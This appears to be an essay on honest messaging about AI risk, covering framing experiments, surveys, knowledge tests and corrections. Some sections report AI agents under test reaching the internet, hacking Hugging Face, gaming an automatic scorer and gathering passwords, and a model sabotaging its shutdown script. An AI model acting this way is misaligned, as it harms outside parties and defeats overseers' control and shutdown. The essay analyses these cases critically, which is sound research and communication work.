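Messages about AI's environmental effects show how much a writer's choice of facts matters. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly gave Americans a text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its environmental costs, or no text. The final sample was 2,142 people. The positive text reported an estimate that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% when combined with other policies and clean power. The negative text reported that adding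 AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Both claims came from published research and could be true together.

Readers then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4, so the two groups ended up about 50 points apart. Whether the text credited a scientist or a news outlet made almost no difference. The effects on policy support were smaller. The negative text raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, and the positive text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4.

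Each group that read a text rated itself as less well informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. Readers may have realised the subject was more complicated than they had thought, but their opinions still moved a long way in the direction the text argued. No group read both texts, so the experiment can't show what people would have concluded with more complete information.

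None of these experiments on AI frames measured whether people's beliefs about AI became more accurate, and none reported how well people could tell true claims about AI from false ones (discernment).

| Experiment | What it measured | Closest thing to a test of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Concern about catastrophic and present harms, and support for AI policies | Belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI |
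| Fearful and hopeful articles | Concern, support for regulation and a pause, intention to learn more | None |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Which messages people found compelling, as a sign of mobilisation | None |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Beliefs about AI's effects, support for policies, interest in AI products | How informed people felt, and whether they understood the text |

### The story that changed doubters' minds

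In July 2026, nine months after the test of job and extinction messages, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, which gave campaigners a real example to use. The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages on AI risk at the time. It used focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and "dial tests", in which people turn a dial to record their reactions as they listen.

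Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests. On 28 and 29 July, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them, and Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable".

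The summary gives no sample size or scores, so we can't tell how large the improvement was. Engagious also dropped a claim from the script that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction. Any of these changes might have helped, and the two rounds may have involved different people.

The story also wasn't needed to win support for the policies. In the first round, participants had already backed all six proposed measures, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The story apparently changed their view of the danger, so it matters more whether that change was justified.

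Some of it probably was. A company head who warns about his own product may be sincere, but he may also be advertising how powerful it is, and conservatives had reason to discount his word. A break-in that the victim has confirmed is much better evidence. But the script used the break-in to support several "future problems" at once, including people using AI to gain control over others, and agents acting without human direction provide very little evidence about that.

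### What the investigators found

The most detailed accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August, six days after the last dial test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's version. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, almost all from 7 to 13 July.

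Tens of thousands of agents began a test of hacking ability. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and some of those agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. A message that accurately reflected what was known in July would therefore have needed correcting in August.

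The phrases that Engagious uses to summarise its script can be compared with these reports.

| Engagious' wording | What the reports support | What a listener might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Open AI model" | About 700 agents took part, mostly running an unreleased research model | One chatbot went rogue |
| "escaping its 'sandbox'" | Agents reached the internet during tests with reduced safeguards | The system got away and is still at large |
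| "hacking others" | Agents broke into Hugging Face and reached other outside systems, during a test of hacking | An AI doing ordinary office work suddenly turned to crime |
| "engaging in deception" | Agents worked hard to fool an automatic scorer | The agents were mainly lying to people |

The wording isn't false, and in the first row it makes the incident sound smaller than it was. "Deception" is the most misleading word. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". That finding is uncertain because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they warn that these agents may have described deceptive behaviour too charitably.

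### Evidence and vividness

The incident leaves little doubt that AI agents can get round technical restrictions, work together without permission and break into a company that nobody told them to attack. It is also strong evidence of poor oversight at OpenAI, which a story about rogue machines can easily leave out. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. One of its teams had noticed the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was.

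The reassuring account, that people stopped the agents, is also incomplete. The attack on Hugging Face died down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why so many ended then. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity a week later, began shutting down the remaining runs, and on 20 July connected its agents to the break-in.

The incident is weaker evidence about the chatbots people use every day. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the tendency to compromise computer systems "can drop over 100x" with the software and instructions used for the public version of ChatGPT. The company measured this itself, and a hundredfold drop from one run in a hundred still leaves one in ten thousand. But a message implying that ordinary ChatGPT users face the same behaviour would exaggerate what happened.

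It is harder to judge whether the incident supports fears that AI will seek power. Most of the agents' activity served the narrow aim of passing a test, but OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This looks like instrumental convergence, because these help with almost any goal. It may also have a more ordinary explanation, since OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams and believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training.

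A calculation shows how far the incident could reasonably move someone's belief about extinction. Suppose a listener's credence in an eventual AI catastrophe is 2%, and she thinks an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by now if the world is heading for catastrophe and a 30% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her credence should rise to about 4%. To end up at 30%, she would have to think the incident 21 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe. That is hard to defend, because careless testing could produce such an incident in either world. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of this kind to ask whether agents would have done something even worse in other circumstances. That was not among the seven questions in METR's own brief investigation.

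Much of what makes the story memorable has no bearing on these questions. The agents called themselves a "swarm", and one wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board. Quoting these words makes readers picture excited conspirators, but language models learn from human writing and would probably produce such phrases whatever was going on inside them. Engagious' participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, possibly because the script had mentioned Hollywood. Unlike the machines in those films, which set out to kill people, these agents were trying to cheat on a test.

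Vividness doesn't always exaggerate, however. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their own systems had gone rogue too, so someone who thinks such incidents happen at more than one company is right. A fair message can use the story as long as it makes clear what the story supports:

> In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. No person told them to attack; they were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs and needed about a week to trace the attack to its own agents. The incident shows that a leading company can lose track of what its AI systems are doing, but it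 is much weaker evidence about whether AI could ever escape human control for good.

### Would an informed reader feel misled?

Any frame leaves things out, so communicators need a way to tell harmless omissions from misleading ones. They can ask whether a reader who later learned everything the writer knew would feel misled by what the message left out. She wouldn't mind that the message above omits the name of the test, but she probably would mind if it had omitted the reduced safeguards, because knowing about them might have changed her conclusion.

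The test applies equally to reassurance. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" were involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That sentence is accurate, but about 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards switched off. A reader who saw only that sentence could easily conclude that the public would never use any of the models involved, and an informed reader could feel misled by it.

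Writers are poor judges of their own omissions because they left out the facts that seemed unimportant to them. A better test is to ask someone who disagrees with the message for the three most important missing facts, then show those facts to a few readers who have seen only the message and ask whether their opinion of the danger changes. If it does, at least one of the facts belongs in the message. If a thirty-second advertisement has no room for it, the writer needs to make a smaller claim. The writer can discount objections from readers who only dislike the conclusion, but a writer who dismisses every objection for this reason should doubt their own judgment.

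Both environmental texts would probably fail. Someone who read only about savings in buildings would want to know that AI also uses a great deal of electricity, and someone who read only about Ireland would want to know about the savings.

Whether the jobs frame is honest depends on who uses it and why. A trade union that worries about jobs and campaigns for retraining uses it honestly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends the frame to people with a different concern. It proposes using everyday worries to build demand for measures against AI risks generally, and says in a footnote that warnings of mortal danger moved its own writers to act. If a group wants a law mainly to prevent extinction, a supporter who joined to protect her job may feel used when she finds out.

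Engagious planned its script in a similar way. It opens with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then uses the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophe. It ends by asking for measures that include an emergency "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips, neither of which would save anyone's job. The script could keep its opening and still pass the test if Engagious told listeners which measures would help with which problems.

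## Testing whether a message made beliefs more accurate

Most tests of messages about AI measure whether people became more worried or more supportive of a law. These measures don't show whether beliefs became more accurate, because a misleading message can easily increase worry or support, and an accurate one can reduce worry, for instance by teaching a frightened audience that most researchers are less alarmed than the audience is. To test accuracy, researchers need questions with right answers and a comparison group that never saw the message.

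### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued at Harvard University for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

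Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They used the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but told people to assume that companies develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and 89 did both.

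Among those 89, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger than it was because it is the midpoint of a range, and it rose 20 points when the middle person chose the next range up. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

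People who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The ten "experts" gave themselves that label, and only two of them changed their answers, so their downward shift means little. The newcomers may have shifted so much because they learned from arguments that were new to them, or because they knew fewer replies and were easier to persuade.

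Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave roughly the same estimates as people who didn't. Afterwards, those who had known least tended to give higher estimates than the rest. They may have raised their estimates too far, and may lower them once they hear more counterarguments. Or the others may have made up their minds long ago and listened less openly. A second survey a few months later could have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

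### What the Harvard results can and cannot support

The event had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour on some other subject. Something about the evening probably did raise their estimates, since such a consistent rise is hard to explain otherwise. The cause could have been the arguments, Soares' manner or the mood of the room. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered beforehand but not afterwards. If unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave without answering, the results overstate the rise.

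Soares also wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. The paper discloses this, and his involvement doesn't make the figures wrong, but someone with no stake in the result should run the next survey.

The paper's most impressive number is a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. It comes from the 35 people who changed their answers. One hypothesis is that each of them was equally likely to go up or down, and the other is that the probability of going up was 29/35, exactly the share who did:

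(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

The second hypothesis fits the data as well as any fixed probability can, because Kestin and Soares took that probability from the data. The ratio is still good evidence that upward moves were more common than downward ones, but it doesn't show why people moved or whether AI is dangerous. Testing whether AI is dangerous would require comparing the chance of such a shift if the danger is real with the chance if it is not. A gifted speaker could produce the shift in either case, which would make the ratio of those chances close to 1. Kestin and Soares's method also gives a ratio of 4 to 1 for the experts' downward shift, based on only two people moving in the same direction.

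Kestin and Soares also found that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident (a modest correlation of 0.29), which they treat as further evidence of "belief updates". If they mean that people sincerely changed their minds, the correlation gives some support, because somebody who ticks a higher box out of politeness has little reason to feel surer. But it isn't evidence that people responded correctly to what they heard. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, talking to an AI adviser made unsure people far more confident but no more accurate. A good response to new evidence can also lower confidence. Someone who is sure of her 50% estimate has reason to become less sure when she learns that a quarter of surveyed researchers say 1% or less.

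The shift may nevertheless have been an improvement. By the midpoint rule, a person who went from 50% to 70% became more accurate if the evidence warrants an estimate above 60% on the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded. Soares would presumably say it does, while Paul Christiano, who sees roughly even odds of an AI takeover in such a world, would presumably say the person had been closer before. The researchers' median of 10% can't settle this disagreement, because the question they answered didn't include the same assumption. Attendees may also have learned things the survey didn't ask about, such as why an AI might resist being switched off. A few factual questions would have shown whether they had.

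### Counting worried people

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes an earlier study by an advocacy group, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people each read or watched one news item warning about human extinction from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that this will happen within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group, and participants could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. If the right figure is near the AI researchers' median of 5% or 10%, the participants' average became less accurate.

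Existential Risk Observatory counted a participant as a success if their estimate rose, and recorded "no effect" if it stayed the same or fell. Suppose that 40 of 100 viewers raise their estimates by ten points and another 40 lower theirs by ten. The average hasn't changed, but this method records 40 successes and no failures. After a commenter objected, the group replied that the full paper also reports average changes, which do include people who became less worried.

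In April 2023 Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, *The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down*, raised estimates the most, by an average of 11 points. Another *Time* article raised them by only about 4 points, while a video from Fox News, which participants trusted less, raised them by about 8. These results don't fit the group's suggestion that trusted outlets have a larger effect, though with 50 people per item, some of the differences may be due to chance. The ranking also favours the items that frighten people most, so a campaign that used it to choose material would drift towards the most extreme claims, whether or not they were the best supported.

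One reader of the first study didn't want success to mean that "X% more people now have a new nightmare", and asked for another measure. The same participants could have answered questions about what the news item had taught them, so the reader was wrongly told that the original measure was unavoidable.

The group also tracks how many Americans name AI when asked for the three most likely causes of human extinction. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in 2026. The group admits that the 34% means little by itself, but still calls those who name AI "aware" and everyone else "unaware". Someone who has read the arguments about AI risk and thinks nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids are more likely to end humanity would count as unaware. The question therefore measures how people rank AI against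 other dangers, which depends partly on whether they agree with those arguments.

A smaller pilot shows how answer choices can help to produce the desired result. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans, including 20 friends and relatives, read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI and say whether it had changed their concern. They could choose "less concerned", "no change", or slightly, moderately or much "more concerned". Although 79% chose one of the three "more concerned" answers, people answering at random would do so 60% of the time. On Wilson's scale, which runs from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned", the readers averaged 1.5, while random answers would average 1.0.

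Wilson concludes that the texts had a moderate effect on concern, based on a Cohen's f of 0.228. That figure measures how much concern differed between readers of the four texts, so it would have been zero if all four had raised concern equally, even by a large amount. Wilson regards the small sample as the study's main limitation, but a larger sample would not solve this problem, because the study had no group that read something else and did not measure concern beforehand.

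One of Wilson's texts also told readers that people who know more about AI are generally more concerned about its catastrophic risks. This is doubtful as a general rule, because the members of the public whom AI Impacts polled started with a median estimate of 11%, slightly above the AI researchers' median. A reader who believed the claim and became more worried still counted as a success.

### Telling true claims from false ones

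Misinformation researchers have a better measure, borrowed from experiments on the senses. They show people a list of true and false statements and ask which are true. Accepting a true statement is a "hit", and accepting a false one is a "false alarm". *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why people accept false statements. They may be unable to tell true from false, accept most claims of any kind, or accept whatever suits their existing views.

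Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell true from false (discernment) from a general readiness to say "true" or "false" (response bias). Its usual measure of discernment is d′, pronounced "d-prime", and its usual measure of response bias is c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of zero means people accept false claims as often as true ones. In *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, a negative c means people lean towards answering "true". The sign depends on which answers count as hits, and *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* uses the opposite sign.

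Suppose an audience takes a quiz about AI before and after a talk, accepting 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones before, and 80% and 62% after. Discernment barely changes, going from 0.253 − (−0.253) = 0.51 to 0.842 − 0.305 = 0.54. Response bias goes from 0 to −0.57, which means the audience has become much more inclined to accept any claim in the quiz. If the quiz has equal numbers of true and false claims, the share of correct answers falls slightly, from 60% to 59%. An organiser who had asked only about true claims would have reported a 20-point rise in knowledge.

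The next table compares that talk with two others, using invented figures.

| Audience | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discernment (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any talk | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| After a talk that makes people believe more | 80% | 62% | 0.54 | −0.57 |
| After a talk that makes people doubt more | 38% | 20% | 0.54 | +0.57 |
| After a talk that teaches people the facts | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |

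Dismissing all talk of AI risk as hype could produce the result in the third row, and so could a well-meant warning about misinformation if it made people suspicious of everything. An organiser who counted only how many false claims people rejected would consider either message a success.

A quiz with both true and false claims can still give a misleading result if the true claims are mostly alarming and the false ones mostly reassuring, or the reverse. Suppose a frightening talk raises acceptance of alarming claims to 80% if they are true and 62% if they are false, and lowers acceptance of reassuring claims to 38% if they are true and 20% if they are false. On a quiz of alarming truths and reassuring falsehoods, people would accept 80% of the truths and 20% of the falsehoods, and discernment would seem to have more than tripled, from 0.51 to 1.68. On a quiz with equal numbers of all four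 kinds of claim, they would accept 59% of the truths and 41% of the falsehoods, for a discernment of 0.46, slightly worse than before the talk. An AI company could make its own advertising seem to improve discernment in the same way, by using a quiz of reassuring truths and alarming falsehoods.

Hubeny and colleagues dealt with the same problem in politics by showing Democrats and Republicans true and false statements that favoured each party. This let them measure how much more readily people accepted claims from their own side. For AI, the four kinds of statement could look like this:

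| | Alarming | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| True | In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, though no person had told them to. | In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, a quarter of the researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 1% or less. |
| False | In that survey, most researchers said such a disaster was more likely than not. | An AI system can take only the steps that its programmers wrote in advance. |

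One statement of each kind would be far too few. The cyber hygiene study had two false items, so a participant could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. Six statements of each kind, 24 in all, would give a much finer measure.

### A test that either side could fail

Suppose a university wants to know whether Soares' 13-minute talk makes people better informed. It recruits 1,000 adults who did not choose to attend an event about AI and randomly assigns each to one of four videos of the same length. The first group watches Soares' talk. The second watches an equally skilled speaker argue that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction. The third watches the two speakers question each other, and the fourth, the control group, watches a talk about travel.

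Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the videos or from chance. The opposing talk helps show whether estimates changed because of the evidence or the speaker's skill. If Soares raises estimates of extinction risk by six points and his opponent lowers them by six, the university has learned mainly that good speakers can change people's estimates. The two talks could still have very different effects on what viewers know.

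Everyone then judges the 24 statements. Someone who is worried about AI and someone who isn't should write the statements together and drop any whose truth they can't agree on. Some statements should cover matters neither speaker mentions, because viewers draw their own conclusions from what they hear. For example, someone who has just watched Soares may assume most researchers agree with him.

Participants also estimate how many of every hundred researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey said 1% or less, and how many said 25% or more. The right answer to each is about 25. Participants then explain the best reason for the view they reject, and graders score the explanations without knowing which video each person saw.

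For each statement, participants say how sure they are of their answer, from 50% to 100%. Suppose the control group gets 60% of the answers right and is 65% sure of each one, while Soares' viewers get 62% right and are 85% sure. His viewers know slightly more, but their average Brier score is worse, at 0.29 against 0.24, because they are far too sure of their wrong answers. The number of right answers alone would not show this, and the extra confidence would have counted as a good sign in the Harvard survey.

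The university should also record people's estimates of extinction risk, but not mark them right or wrong. It could ask half the participants for an estimate both before and after the video, and the other half only after, to check whether the early question affects the later answer.

Everyone answers the same questions again a month later, because the effects of persuasion often fade, and people may forget facts and lose fears at different speeds. If they remember the fear but forget the reasons for it, a message that passed the test on the first day could fail it a month later. The researchers should also check whether more people drop out of one group than another, since this was a possible problem at Harvard.

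About 250 people per group should be enough. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, groups of that size give about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points. Wilson paid about $126 for 80 people who took some three minutes each. At that rate, 1,000 people for half an hour would cost about $16,000, not counting the follow-up.

Before collecting any data, the university should publish its criteria for success. A reasonable rule is that, compared with the control group, viewers must have higher discernment, a more accurate idea of how much experts disagree and a Brier score that is no worse, both on the day of viewing and a month later. They must also not become more willing to accept false claims that suit the speaker's side.

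The organisers should keep the questions secret, because a speaker who knew them could teach people the answers. Even a perfect score would not show that someone's estimate of the chance of extinction is right, but the test would at least identify speakers who change that estimate by teaching people falsehoods.

### What people think after deliberating

Knowledge tests can't show which AI policies people should want, because that depends partly on their values. One possible benchmark is what ordinary people conclude after hearing both sides. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and answers the survey again. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the aim as showing what the entire public would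 think "under good conditions".

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll about AI chatbots that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held with Meta in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, for example from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain.

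In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points, so participants did not simply become less critical. In all four countries, fewer people afterwards thought that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically, so participants did not become readier to agree with everything either. This looks more like learning than a general change of mood, though the truth of some of these statements is disputed.

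The poll had a control group of 1,108 people who answered both surveys but did not deliberate, and their answers show why one is necessary. In the United States, participants' average support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them fell by nearly 1 point, but the control group's support also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77. Nearly two-fifths of the apparent effect of deliberation therefore also appeared in the control group. Only 4 of the 36 American comparisons showed a statistically significant difference from the control group, compared with 11 in Spain, and chance alone would produce about two of the American ones. Chang and colleagues made these comparisons only for the policy proposals, so the rise in positive views of AI may have had causes other than deliberation.

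Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, and they may have been more enthusiastic about technology than those who didn't. Meta has as much interest in a hopeful public as Soares has in a worried one. An outside advisory committee checked the briefing materials, a safeguard the Harvard event lacked.

Later polls have also found that people accept more uses of AI under certain conditions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 poll that the lab ran with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Its 503 participants in the United States and India favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were open to those uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises an experiment with a control group, in which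 people became more supportive of AI in decision-making after learning about specific uses.

People were more favourable to AI after these polls and more afraid of it after the Harvard event. These results are compatible, because a person can want a helpful chatbot and fear a superhuman one. But neither result shows what an informed public thinks about AI as a whole. The Stanford lab's polls have covered chatbots, agents and, the lab says, a Colorado law on automated decisions, and none focused on extinction.

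Deliberative polls can also provide a standard for judging other kinds of influence. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to chat with a language model either about policies from four earlier deliberative polls or about travel. On average, people who discussed the policies changed their views in the same direction as the polls' participants had, while those who talked about travel showed no such pattern. This standard is appealing because people who disagree about the right answer may still agree on a fair way to reach one. But a fair process can lead to a wrong answer, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that people may reach similar conclusions for very different reasons.

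A deliberative poll on extinction would put Soares and a well-informed sceptic on the same panel, in front of people who had not bought the book. If participants' estimates also rose there and their knowledge improved, the Harvard result would look more like learning. If their estimates fell, the newcomers at Harvard had probably heard too little from sceptics. Participants might also end up about as divided as they began, like the superforecasters and AI specialists in the 2022 tournament.

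## Correcting false and misleading claims

A good correction gets people to stop believing a false claim without making them doubt true ones. The risk of creating doubt is easy to overlook, because telling people they can't trust anything they read about AI will also reduce their belief in falsehoods. Most audiences don't need to be made more distrustful in general. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined experiments with 194,438 participants and found that people were better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true. A correction should therefore address one particular claim, and it helps to know the usual ways such claims mislead.

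### How companies manufactured doubt

In a 1969 memo, the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the big American tobacco companies had for decades deceived the public about smoking. Oil companies and their allies adopted many of the same techniques against climate science.

One way to mislead people is to cite accurate facts selectively. In January 1954 tobacco companies ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. It said that research suggested many possible causes of lung cancer, which was true but drew attention away from the strong evidence that smoking was one of them. People who denied global warming often measured temperature trends from 1998, an exceptionally hot year, which made temperatures over the following decade look flat.

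The 1954 advertisement also said there was "no proof" that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. Science rarely offers certainty, so someone who demands it can reject any amount of evidence. People who warn about AI can make the same demand when they ask for a guarantee that no system will ever escape control. Honest doubters on either side can say what evidence would be enough to convince them.

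Attacks on motives shift attention from the evidence to the people presenting it. In 2009 someone stole emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and critics treated the phrase "hide the decline" as proof of fraud. The phrase referred to a decline in tree-ring measurements, which had stopped tracking temperature. Several inquiries found no fraud, though one criticised the scientists for a lack of openness.

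Campaigns can also present experts from the wrong field. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, had advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on its funding of medical research. In 1998 he promoted a petition against the Kyoto climate treaty that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. A degree in medicine or engineering was enough to sign, and very few signatories studied climate.

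Spotting one of these techniques doesn't show that a claim is false. Evidence about AI catastrophe is uncertain, AI companies do have financial motives, and a physicist can be right about the climate.

### How warnings exaggerate

People who warn about a danger can mislead by presenting a worst case as a forecast. Paul Christiano's "coin flip" estimate, for example, applied to a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 50% chance in an all-out race to build AI and a 5% chance otherwise, and thinks the chance of such a race is 30%. Her overall estimate is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%, so a headline that quotes only the 50% makes her estimate seem nearly three times as high as it is.

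Another mistake is to describe a test as if it were a real-world event. It can also be misleading to dismiss a real incident as "only a test". In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's real systems while taking a test.

Old figures mislead when people present them as current. AI changes so fast that a correct number can be badly wrong two years later, and a reassuring number can go out of date as easily as an alarming one. Anyone who still quotes the February 2026 judgement that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control should add that it predates the summer's incidents.

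### Four claims from the AI debate

**"ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write an email."** Fortune's *How much water does AI use?* reported that ChatGPT, using GPT-4, consumes 519 millilitres of water to write 100 words, crediting The Washington Post and the University of California, Riverside. Shaolei Ren, a researcher at that university, had earlier estimated about half a litre for 10 to 50 responses from the older model GPT-3, according to Inzonex's *AI water consumption*.

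Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, traces the increase to the assumed electricity use per query, which was 4 watt-hours in the older estimate and 140 in the newer one. The 140 watt-hour figure was high even at the time. Xataka On's *Sam Altman Claims ChatGPT’s Water and Energy Consumption Is Negligible* cites 2.9 watt-hours, based on data from May 2024, as a high estimate for a ChatGPT query.

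Google estimates that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, about a two-thousandth of the bottle. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Google counts only the water that cools its data centres, while the bottle also includes water used to generate electricity. But the bottle figure assumes 519 millilitres for 140 watt-hours, or 3.7 millilitres per watt-hour. At that rate, Google's 0.24 watt-hours would take about 0.9 millilitres, still almost 600 times less than the bottle.

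Google's figure is the company's own estimate of its footprint, and it is a median, so half of all prompts use more. It also leaves out the water used in training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has given a similar figure of about 0.3 millilitres per query, but Xataka On notes that he didn't explain what it covers. Even if each prompt uses little water, a large data centre could still harm a town that is short of water.

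**"An AI rewrote its own code to avoid being shut down."** Judd Rosenblatt, who runs an AI company, opened an article in The Wall Street Journal with this claim in June 2025. He was referring to an experiment by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which gave OpenAI's model o3 simple maths problems and a script that would shut it down partway through. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

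Rosenblatt went on to describe the test, but his opening alone gave quite a different impression. The model edited a small file that the researchers had put within its reach. It did not change its own code, and nobody outside the laboratory was trying to switch it off. Palisade suggested that training might have rewarded the model more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions. Even so, 7 failures in 100 is a bad result for a system with clear orders.

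**"Risk warnings are only marketing."** In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the danger. Ng answered that he hadn't alleged a conspiracy.

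Ng's narrower point may well be right, since a company can gain from rules that hurt its rivals or from sounding powerful. But many people who warn about AI have no product to sell. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. That was six years before ChatGPT, when companies had little to market.

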